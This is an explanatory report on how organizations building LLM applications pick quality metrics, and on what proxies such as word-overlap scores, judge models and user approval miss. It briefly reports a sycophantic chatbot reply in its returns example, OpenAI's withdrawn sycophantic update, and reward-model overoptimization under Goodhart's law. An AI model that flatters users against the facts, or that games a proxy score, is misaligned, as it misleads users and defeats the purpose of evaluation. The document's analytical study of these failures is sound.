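# How organizations deploying LLM applications choose quality metrics, and what those metrics miss

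## What a quality metric is, and where LLM products use one

A quality metric is a number that a team uses to represent how good its product's answers are. Many companies run products on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. The people who maintain these products repeatedly have to decide whether a changed version is better than the one customers already have. Nobody can read every answer, so teams track metrics. Nearly all of these metrics are proxies, which teams measure in place of something they care about but cannot easily observe.

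### What an LLM application is

An LLM application contains much more than a model. Most companies that build one do not train the model, but send text to it through a programming interface and get text back. They add a prompt with standing instructions, a retrieval step that looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, tools that let the model take actions (such as issuing a refund or canceling an order), and a user interface. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek et al., 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners, therefore separates model-level evaluation, which tests a model's general capabilities on benchmarks, from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system and the setting in which people use it.

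A benchmark can measure something very different from what matters in a product. *AI Evals*, a guide that two instructors compiled from questions in their course for engineers and product managers, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it picked the right order, and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. They can learn very little about either from a high score on a benchmark of graduate-level science.

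Testing an LLM product is harder than testing ordinary software. A function that adds sales tax has one correct result for each input, but a question to a support chatbot has many acceptable answers. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier work on benchmarks that found no automatic way to determine whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing. The output also varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A team that trains its own model can hold back part of its labeled data for testing, but a team that uses a provider's general-purpose model usually starts without such data and has to write its own test cases, often for questions on which reasonable users disagree about what a good answer is.

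### The returns question

This invented example is the test case for each kind of metric discussed below. A shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer writes to its support chatbot: "I bought these headphones 40 days ago, so I can still return them, right?" The shop's staff have written a reference answer, an example of a correct response: "No, items may be returned within 30 days of purchase." The table shows three replies the chatbot might give, assuming the retrieval step has put the current returns policy in the prompt.

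| Reply | Fluent | Grounded | Correct | Helpful | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, items may be returned within 60 days of purchase." | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, at first |
| B: "Sorry, the 30-day window closed ten days ago." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: "I can't confirm that, so I'm passing you to a colleague." | Yes | No policy claim to check | No answer given | Partly | Mixed |

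A fluent reply reads as natural, grammatical English, and all three replies do. A grounded reply is supported by the documents the system was given, whether or not those documents are right. Reply B is grounded because the policy gives a 30-day window and the customer wrote that the purchase was 40 days ago, so the window closed ten days ago. Reply A is not grounded here, but if the system had retrieved an old policy page with a 60-day window, the same sentence would be grounded and still wrong.

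An answer's correctness is judged against ground truth, the verdict on the answer that a team treats as right when it checks a metric. Here the ground truth comes from a record, the shop's policy, but in many products an expert has to provide it.

A helpful reply brings the customer closer to resolving their issue. Reply B does this because it avoids a pointless shipment, though it would be more helpful, and no more correct, if it also mentioned the warranty. Reply C's helpfulness depends on what the retrieval step found. With the policy in the prompt, the reply is an unnecessary delay. If retrieval had found nothing, it would have been the best of the three.

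"Welcome" means only that the customer is glad to get the reply. Reply A, the welcome one, confirms what the customer hoped. If a chatbot gives Reply A because the customer hoped for it, the chatbot is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with a user more than the facts support.

### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

"Our bot is 95% accurate" packs several separate decisions into one phrase. Van der Maden and colleagues pull them apart with four terms.

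The construct is the thing that matters, stated in the abstract. For the shop, it might be that customers get correct answers about returns. The measurement is how the team observes it. For example, a support staff member reads 200 replies and checks each against the policy. The metric is the resulting number, such as the share of replies marked correct. The criterion is the pass mark, say 98% before release. An expert's written comments on the replies would also be a measurement, but not a metric, because they yield no number.

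The example in the interview study uses the F1 score, a common metric for systems that sort items into classes. It combines precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) with recall (the share of items that should have been flagged that the system did flag) in the formula F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, accuracy is the construct, F1 is the metric, and "F1 > 0.95" is the criterion. The 0.95 threshold comes from a judgment about how many errors the product's users can tolerate, not from the formula.

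A mismatch between a metric and the quality it is meant to measure does the most damage, because the number looks the same either way. A team that wants to measure helpfulness might record completed tasks, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, each of which captures a different part of it. Anthropic gives a starker example in which an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. One team could check the agent's message and another could check the database, and both could call their metric "bookings made".

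In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) trace much of the trouble to a missing step. Social scientists explicitly define a broad concept before they build an instrument to measure it. People who work on machine learning, they argue, appear to go straight from the vague concept to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, two teams can report different accuracies for the same replies. Suppose the chatbot answers the returns question with replies A, B and C once each. A team that counts a handover to a colleague as a failure would report an accuracy of one in three, while a team that scores only the replies that give an answer would report one in two.

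### From test set to live use

Suppose the shop's team rewrites the chatbot's prompt and wants to know whether to release the new version. The usual path has three stages.

In offline evaluation, the team runs a new version on a fixed set of test cases and scores the results before release. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Sets that teams rerun on every change often grow past 100 cases, according to *AI Evals*. The test is quick and repeatable, and no customer sees a bad answer, but it can give false confidence if the cases don't resemble what customers ask.

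In an A/B test, the software randomly assigns real users to the old prompt or the new one, and the team compares a metric between the groups. Random assignment makes the comparison reliable because, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they get. The test often takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic to tell a real difference from noise.

Online evaluation continues after release, on live conversations. Some writers also count A/B tests as online evaluation. Live questions rarely come with reference answers, so teams use measurements that do not need one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns offline evaluation to known failures, and online evaluation to new failures and shifts in what users ask.

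OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluated a model update before and after release. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which it describes as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. Experts talked to the model, staff ran safety checks, and a small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good and the test users seemed to like the update, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began the rollout on April 24, 2025, and watched early usage over the weekend. On April 28 it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

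So a good offline score, even with a good A/B test behind it, can accompany a bad release. A narrower problem is whether the offline score at least predicts the A/B test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works it out for a support agent much like the shop's. Offline, the team checks whether each reply resolves the ticket correctly under policy. Online, it records whether the customer's problem was resolved with no handover to a person and no further contact within seven days. Write X for the observed change in the offline score and τ for the true change in the online outcome. The team can safely release a change without an A/B test only where

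P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x) ≤ α,

that is, where the chance of no improvement or actual harm, given the offline result x, stays below a limit α that the team has chosen. It can drop a change untested where the chance of a real improvement is equally small. Everything in between needs an A/B test.

A team can't calculate this probability from the test set alone. It depends on how offline and online changes have moved together across many past releases, not on whether offline scores agree with human judgment on individual replies. Noise can also make the relationship look weaker in past data than it is. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, the true offline change explains 60% of the variation in the true online change, but noise in both measurements reduces the figure in the team's records to 24%. Better statistics can correct for that noise, but the underlying relationship may itself be weak. It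 was weak across 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments from a media site, even though both sides were measured precisely, and the rule sent every change to an A/B test. Headlines are very different from support replies, so this result is more a warning than an estimate. Teams that do find a strong relationship face another problem. Once they release changes on offline scores alone, they stop collecting the online results that would show whether the relationship still holds, unless they keep sending a random share of those changes to A/B tests.

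Meta has had more success. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user of an AI assistant would come back for a new session within six hours. They scored candidate versions of the assistant on 4,832 fixed examples, then used past experiments to convert differences in score into predicted changes in engagement. On 113 later comparisons from eight A/B tests, the raw classifier score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. The converted score never did, and its F1 was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the raw score. Predictions matched the A/B results less closely when the two versions used models of similar capability, which is the usual situation when a team edits a prompt. Because the method predicts engagement, a customer who returns within six hours to complain about reply A counts the same as one who returns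 satisfied.

Offline and live results can also differ because users change what they ask when the model changes, which is the subject of *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026). If the shop's new chatbot handles simple returns well, customers may start bringing it disputes about damaged goods. Its live success rate could then fall even though it beats the old version on every question in the fixed test set. In that situation, the team can't rely on the offline ranking to predict the A/B ranking and has to run the live experiment.

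### Four families of metric

Teams compute four kinds of metrics along this path. Word overlap and fluency scores compare a reply's wording with a reference answer, or rate how natural the text is. Judge scores come from a judge model, which is a language model that the team prompts to score another model's output (LLM-as-a-judge). Task success measures whether the user's job got done, as shown by completion, resolution or acceptance. User approval counts positive signals from users, such as a thumbs-up, a reaction or a preference vote. Because word overlap needs a reference answer, teams use it mostly in offline evaluation. They can use judge models both before and after release. User approval requires real users, while task success can also be measured with simulated ones.

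All four are proxies, and a proxy can stop tracking its target once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and it is now known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They treated one large model's scores as the true scores, trained smaller models to imitate them, and then optimized answers against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest, the true score followed R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved the output from its starting point and α and β are constants fitted to the data.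 The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by extreme amounts. A team can run into this problem without training a model, because trying thirty prompts and keeping the one with the best score is the same kind of selection.

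## How product teams choose their metrics

Most teams that build LLM products judge quality first by having people read the answers. Automatic scores usually come second. In some surveys, three in ten respondents do not evaluate at all. Teams that use readers still have to turn some of the readers' impressions into numbers. Their choice of metric depends on what makes an answer good, and also on colleagues, existing logs and available time.

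### What teams measure

Four studies since the start of 2025 report how people who build these products say they evaluate them. Van der Maden and colleagues held 19 interviews between February and May 2025, mostly with people who build on another company's model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey, keeping only the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025. In July 2026, Yaron presented a survey of 1,048 people in a talk titled *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*.

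| Study | Answers | People check outputs | Judge models | No evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviews | 12 used vibe checks, 15 used experts | 3 | Not counted |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 | 74% | 52% | Not reported |
| LangChain | 1,340 | About 42% | About 38% | 29.5% |
| Yaron | 1,048 | 61% | 41% | 11% have no formal process |

LangChain's figures are higher, at 59.8% for human review and 53.3% for judge models, because they cover only the respondents who evaluate. The table converts them to shares of everyone who answered. After conversion, the two large surveys nearly agree on judge models. They differ more on human checking, perhaps because Yaron's answer option included "vibe checks", in which the makers of a product try it out informally and judge whether the answers feel right. Some people who do this every day might not call it review.

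Judge models were much rarer in the interviews, which may be partly because survey respondents tick every box that applies, while interviewees mention what comes to mind. The interviews also took place earlier, and many interviewees had little testing infrastructure. The figures from Pan and colleagues are also imprecise. Only 31 people answered their question about evaluation methods, so 74% is 23 people and 52% is 16, and sampling error alone could move either figure by 15 points or more.

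None of the four studies drew a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own networks. LangChain sells an evaluation product, which it promotes at the end of its survey report, and people who know the company have probably thought about evaluation more than most. Yaron is a partner at Amplify Partners, which invests in companies that serve AI engineers. About 68% of the respondents to Yaron's survey work at organizations with fewer than 100 people. These biases probably make evaluation look more common than it is. The studies do support the ordering, since human checking is more common than judge models in all four.

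Many teams record what their product does without scoring it. In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some way to trace their agents' behavior, but only 52.4% ran offline evaluations and 37.3% ran online ones. Evaluation was more common among respondents with agents in production, of whom 44.8% evaluated online and only 22.8% did not evaluate. In DataTalks.Club's 2025–2026 community survey, 38% evaluated by hand and 31% did not evaluate at all.

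Even a basic test set is less common than the advice literature suggests. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. In Yaron's survey, 27% used such a set. The interviewed teams gave practical reasons. Regulated industries publish little data, so experts have to write the cases, which took some teams months. A company that builds a different voice agent for each client can't reuse one client's tests for the next. In some fields, teams also have to wait to find out whether an output was correct. A team whose agent prepares requests for insurance approval learns of a mistake when a patient's approval stalls or money goes missing. Teams that build coding agents get feedback sooner, because they can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

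### From every available metric to a few

An older habit was to run every available metric. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating systems and surveyed 61, about half of them academics. In the survey, 54% agreed that it is good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, which the paper calls a "kitchen sink" approach.

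They did this without much faith in the metrics. While 85% used automatic metrics always or often, only 50% considered them reliable. Far more trusted their own reading of the outputs (71%) or metrics based on how people used a live product (89%). But only 30% tested with users of a live product, and many academics had no such product to test. One interviewee ended up with many metrics because each had flaws that the others did not cover. Others kept old metrics so that they could compare their results with earlier publications. Reporting in a paper was one goal of evaluation for 77% of respondents, and for 63% of those outside academia. (Van der Maden and colleagues cite the 77% as people who evaluate primarily for papers, but the question allowed several goals.)

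The more metrics a team tracks, the more likely at least one is to show an improvement that isn't real. If a team tracks ten unrelated metrics and each has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reporting only the metrics that went up selects for these false improvements.

By 2024, product teams at Microsoft were designing their own measures, though not very systematically. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people there and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 who responded, 182 answered the part about LLMs. In that part, 46.5% confirmed that teams choose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% that teams pick well-known metrics without asking whether they suit the product. But 57% had worked out custom metrics with colleagues and experts, and 54.4% combined subjective ratings with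 mechanical checks. One team that generates closing slides for presentations counts the bullet points and measures sentence length, and separately rates whether the content reflects the source material. An engineer on another team invented a metric that scores ten dimensions and combines the scores into one.

About half of the respondents (50.6%) had tried judge models, sometimes unnecessarily. Nahar and colleagues found teams asking a language model whether generated code had valid syntax, which an ordinary parser can determine exactly. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort, and 36.3% confirmed that teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport these figures, writing that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper mechanisms.

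The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025 also distrusted the standard metrics, but most responded by choosing fewer metrics rather than reporting as many as possible. This difference may be due more to who took part than to a change over time. A researcher whose reviewers expect certain familiar scores has reason to report all of them, while a product team has to explain each number to colleagues and act on it.

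### Reasons for choosing a metric

#### One number that managers can follow

One interviewed team, which worked on content moderation, chose the F1 score because it gave managers a single number. A data scientist on the team thought that reporting precision and recall separately would not help people understand. Managers could see whether F1 had gone up or down without knowing what it was.

F1 can give very different products the same score. A moderation system with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first misses 40% of the posts it should catch, while the second catches 90% of them, but 40% of the posts it flags are innocent. A manager who sees only the F1 score can't tell whether to expect complaints about abuse or about censorship.

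*AI Evals* recommends a different single number, the "pass-all" rate, which is the percentage of test cases that pass every check. The team writes a separate pass-or-fail check for each fault, so anyone who asks why the rate is high or low can look at the results for each check. The guide warns against weighted averages of quality scores, because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 looks like progress even when nobody knows what improved for users.

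The pass-all rate can fall when a team adds checks, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. A chatbot that passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time has a pass-all rate of about 77%. With ten such checks, the rate is about 60%. The guide therefore suggests tracking long-term progress with product metrics, such as how many customers leave.

#### The option that colleagues reject least

At a company that makes case management software, an employee responsible for AI governance called a meeting to settle what the team was measuring. The designers and product managers were talking about user experience, and the engineers were talking about something else. Relevance came up, but people said it was too hard to measure. They ended up with groundedness, which the product managers understood best and which, in the employee's words, "they were rejecting the least".

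A metric chosen this way can still be useful. Groundedness needs no reference answer, and it detects claims that a model makes up. But the team did not choose it as the best measure of quality, and a grounded answer can still be wrong. Reply A, for example, would be wrong if it were based on an outdated policy page.

#### What the software already records

Product teams often start with signals their software collected before it had any AI. Almost all the practitioners Nahar and colleagues interviewed relied on "seen-tried-kept", which records whether users noticed a feature, tried it, and kept what it produced. Microsoft also has a session score called ASHA (Aggregated Session Happiness), which counts a session as successful if the user got through it without failures. Some teams count how often the model apologizes, on the assumption that apologies indicate low confidence.

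Teams rely on counts and clicks partly for convenience, but also because Microsoft's privacy rules prevent developers from reading most customer conversations, so they may have no other data. Of the survey respondents, 24.8% had worked around this with a judge model that rates conversations no employee may read and passes on only its assessment. Another team planned to measure how much users changed generated text before using it.

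These signals are easy to collect, but they can be badly wrong about individual answers. Reply B begins with "Sorry", so an apology count would flag the shop's one correct answer as a problem and miss reply A. In the Microsoft survey, 30.3% of respondents agreed that online metrics give weak signals about output quality.

#### What the team can change

Some teams choose a metric because they know how to improve it. One data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that a measurement was worth keeping if it was easy to interpret and the team knew how to improve it. Several practitioners found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons disappointing because the ratings didn't show what to fix. An answer from a legal research tool can fail in several specific ways, and the team can't tell from a thumbs-down which one occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely complaints so that unhappy users can pick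 a reason.

Actionability is a sensible test, but it favors faults the team can fix. The shop's chatbot team can fix an abrupt tone by editing the prompt, but it may have no control over the policy pages, which another department writes. If the team tracks only what it can fix, it will track tone and stop counting the wrong answers that outdated pages cause, even though those answers harm customers more.

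### The results-actionability gap

Teams often have evaluation results but do not know how to act on them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees had encountered it. The gap has two parts that need different remedies.

The first part is diagnosis. An overall score does not show which component of an LLM product caused a failure. Suppose 40% of the shop chatbot's answers about returns are wrong, most of them like reply A. The retrieval step may be finding an old policy page. The chatbot may be taking a prompt instruction to be accommodating too far. Or the model may have the right page and still follow the customer's hopeful wording. The score is 60% in all three cases, but the team would have to correct the page index in the first, rewrite the prompt in the second, and perhaps change models in the third.

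User comments can be just as hard to trace to a cause. One team asked a range of people to try its training chatbot, and a young Black woman said it was patronizing. The team had not noticed this but accepted the criticism. The problem could have come from the chatbot's persona, its tone, the length of its replies or the order of its questions.

Teams often track overall quality but not the steps that produce it, which makes a drop in quality harder to diagnose. In Yaron's survey, 56% of respondents tracked overall quality or task success in production, but only 16% tracked failed tool calls and 13% tracked retrieval quality. According to Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), which covers the same survey, most respondents adapt their model's behavior only by updating prompts. This is a reasonable first move because prompts are easy to edit, but it won't fix a retrieval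 step that finds the wrong page.

Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect. The shop's team could paste the correct policy page into the prompt by hand and ask the returns question again. If the chatbot now gives reply B, the problem was in the retrieval step. If it still gives reply A, the team should look at the prompt or the model.

This works well for a single clear fault but less well for small or combined ones. If each of 50 test cases passes on 70% of attempts, the overall score has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between runs even when nothing has changed, so the team can't detect a three-point gain from a new prompt without many repeated runs. Changing one component at a time can also miss faults that depend on several components. One interviewee described a failure caused by a combination of six components, which the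 team could find only by building a separate set of tests.

The second part of the gap is deciding what to do about the results. The company that settled on groundedness had no plan for a bad score. When the governance employee asked what would happen at a score of 0.5, the best answer was that the team would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another practitioner said that when results arrived late in development, colleagues shipped the product anyway and promised to deal with the problems later.

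Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unpredictable interactions between the parts of LLM systems. That explanation fits the diagnosis problem, but a team that hasn't agreed on what to do about a score of 0.5 would have the same trouble with a perfectly predictable system. Before computing the first score, the team could write down what score will delay a release and who makes that decision.

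Practical advice conflicts on how much evaluation to plan in advance. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning it from the start. For each component, a team would write down the most likely failure, how it would notice that failure, and what it could adjust. One interviewee did this with a method from safety engineering, listing the outcomes to prevent, deriving requirements from them, and tying every test to a requirement, so that a failed test pointed to a specific part of the product. *AI Evals* generally advises against writing evaluators before building a feature, because an LLM can fail in more ways than anyone can predict. It recommends that teams instead build checks for errors they have found.

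A team can follow both sets of advice if it separates the rules it knows in advance from the failures it is unlikely to predict. The shop knows before launch that no reply may promise a return after 30 days, and can write that check on the first day. *AI Evals* allows for such fixed constraints. The shop is much less likely to predict that customers will phrase their questions in ways that invite a yes. Neither side has tested its advice by comparing teams that followed it with teams that did not.

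### Are vibe checks a stage to outgrow?

Researchers disagree about whether vibe checks are a stopgap. Nahar and colleagues treat manual checking mainly as a burden because it is slow and human judges are inconsistent, and much of the progress they describe consists of automating it. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgment is a necessary adaptation, because the systems' output varies and the questions they handle often have no single right answer. One of their interviewees called vibe checks "irreplaceable". They criticize earlier work for treating vibe checks as a placeholder until better metrics arrive, and they want researchers to help teams do them better.

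That criticism is somewhat unfair to Zhou and colleagues. Van der Maden and colleagues quote their paper on an "in-between phase", but the phrase comes from an interviewee talking about automatic metrics. Zhou and colleagues objected that people read outputs manually without a method and rarely describe the process. In their survey, 77% of respondents examined outputs by hand always or often, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. They asked practitioners to make their manual analysis explicit, which is close to what van der Maden and colleagues want.

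The best argument for vibe checks is that people often discover what they want only when they see an answer that lacks it. *AI Evals* calls the resulting change in standards "criteria drift". Its example is a support agent that passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires. A reviewer may realize only after reading several conversations that this frustrates customers. No metric written beforehand would have accounted for that frustration, and a reviewer working through a checklist might have passed every case.

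In practice, some evaluations also combine a vibe check with a metric. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud, and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet, but still described the outcome as based on vibes. A researcher at an educational company kept a list of the qualities behind each like and dislike, and later gave it to a language model as criteria. The model's scores were of little use, but its examples of strong and weak passages helped the researcher, who still made the final decision.

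But the results of informal checks depend on who does them. The team behind the "patronizing" chatbot had tried it themselves and noticed nothing wrong. In another company's tests, the user was delighted by something the product did that the engineers saw as a bug. The makers of a product know what it is supposed to do, and they often differ from its users in age, background and patience.

Vibe checks are also poor at finding rare problems and small changes. If one conversation in 100 contains a dangerous error, a person who reads 50 random conversations has about a 60% chance of seeing none. That person also can't tell whether a new prompt has cut the rate of wrong answers from 4% to 2%, because both versions will look almost the same.

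Manual checking was the most common method in Yaron's 2026 survey and in earlier ones, but its popularity doesn't settle the dispute, because teams might use it either because it is indispensable or because it is the easiest way to start. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks and conferences and relied on self-reports, so they may have missed teams that had automated their checks successfully or given up on evaluation. Some of their interviewees were uneasy, and one called the team's approach "not at all scientific". Pan and colleagues expect human involvement to last, but they mostly observed experts approving an agent's output before anyone acted on it, which is a much stricter procedure than a vibe check.

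*AI Evals* takes a position between the two. It recommends that one person who knows the users read a varied set of conversations and write down the first thing that goes wrong in each. This person reads at least 30 without help, because a model's suggestions could bias what they notice, and then has a model search for similar cases. They continue to about 100 conversations, or more if new kinds of failure keep appearing, then group the notes and count how many fall in each group. The authors report spending 60–80% of development time on this analysis and on evaluation generally. Their evidence is their own experience with clients and students, and they teach a paid course in the method.

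Their procedure keeps the open-ended reading that van der Maden and colleagues defend and adds the explicit method that Zhou and colleagues found missing. It might also have helped OpenAI's expert testers in April 2025, whose only evidence against the good scores was an impression.

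## Word overlap and fluency scores

Perplexity, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are older than the LLM products that teams now test with them. Researchers designed them to compare language models, translation systems and summarizers. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and the other three measure how closely it resembles a reference answer. None of the four measures whether the text is true.

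### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better. Researchers use perplexity to compare language models on text that the models were not trained on.

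A product team can also compute the perplexity of a chatbot's reply without a reference answer. Low perplexity suggests fluent, ordinary text, but reply A is also fluent and ordinary. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a single bad token has little effect on it. In a 100-token reply, lowering one token's probability from 1/2 to 1/100 raises perplexity by only about 4%, even if that token is the number of days.

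### BLEU and ROUGE

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced a score for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The usual formula, as *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives it, is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of n-grams in the output that also appear in the reference, with each n-gram in the reference matching at most once. The brevity penalty, BP, keeps a system from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to match. It is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words. BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set, so it is better for comparing systems than for judging single sentences.

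Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of similar scores for summaries. The basic one is

ROUGE-N = (n-grams in the reference that the output matches) / (n-grams in the reference).

This measures recall, because a summary should cover what a human summary covers. Many teams now report the F1 version, which also accounts for precision. For a single reply, F1 is twice the number of matching n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in the reply and the reference.

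The shop's reference answer is "No, items may be returned within 30 days of purchase." In lower case, with punctuation removed and hyphens replaced by spaces, it has ten words. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives these results:

| Reply | Words | Words shared | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 10 | 8 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| B (correct) | 9 | 2 ("30" and "days") | 2/9 | 2/10 | 4/19, or 0.21 |
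| C (handover) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team using this score to choose between two prompts would release the one that produces reply A. Longer n-grams widen the gap. With word pairs (ROUGE-2), reply A scores 0.67 and reply B scores 0. BLEU scores for these single sentences are 0.53 and 0, respectively.

If the team added reply B as a second reference, a chatbot that gave exactly that reply would score 1. This helps with correct answers the team has thought of, but it doesn't lower reply A's score.

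### Why one wrong word costs so little

ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight. A ten-word answer that copies the reference but changes one number scores 0.90, and a 50-word answer with the same mistake scores 0.98. Inserting a "not" into an n-word sentence gives a score of 2n/(2n + 1), or about 0.95 for ten words. "Items may not be returned within 30 days of purchase" scores 0.90 against the shop's reference, although it reverses the policy.

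Experiments with deliberately corrupted text show the same weakness. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), researchers had a model put a factual error into every sentence of human-written summaries by replacing a few words. Scores barely fell on BERTScore or on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier test of ten metrics in which ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

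### BERTScore and other embedding-based scores

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" because the former shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent each token in its context. Tokens used in similar ways get similar embeddings. For a reference x and an output y, each with embeddings scaled to length 1,

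R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ), P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ), F = 2PR / (P + R).

The score pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages those similarities. Reply B would get some credit for "window closed", which ROUGE doesn't count.

But "30" and "60" also appear in similar contexts, as do "yes" and "no". If the eight shared words in reply A matched perfectly and the other two matched at 0.8, BERTScore would be 0.96.

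Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, report a BERTScore of 0.97 between a sentence announcing a 2% increase in revenue and one announcing a 20% increase. They also found that "4%" scored as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". The software splits "3.56" into separate pieces, so no single embedding represents its size, while "4" pairs easily with "40". When they compared pairs of sentences from different contexts, with numbers altered by fixed rules, BERTScore identified the pair with the closer numbers 48% of the time, no better than chance. A version trained further on financial documents did no better.

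Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, so a score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling with (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b were 0.85, for example, 0.97 would become 0.80. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the answers rank.

Adding or removing a negation has a small but fairly consistent effect on BERTScore. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept machine translations fixed and altered the references in three language pairs. Negation changes lowered the score by an average of 0.011, and it moved in the wrong direction in 5% of cases. Typos lowered it by 0.094, but they affected between 30% and 90% of the reference. BERTScore can therefore usually detect a flipped negation when nothing else changes, but a shift of 0.011 would be very hard to notice on a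 chatbot's test set, where the wording of every reply varies.

Some teams instead compare one embedding of the whole reply with one of the whole reference, which has similar problems. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a simple example in which most of the models tested failed to place a sentence clearly closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

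### Checking overlap scores against people's verdicts

Research on detecting hallucinations (fluent but false statements) often uses ROUGE to decide which answers are false. A common rule counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reaches 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this rule on answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, gave to about 11,600 questions from three datasets. A judge model also labeled the answers, and three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers.

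The people agreed with only 40% of the ROUGE rule's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of the judge's. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, so ROUGE's main fault here was rejecting correct answers, as it does with reply B. These figures do not give the error rates for ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately selected many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed.

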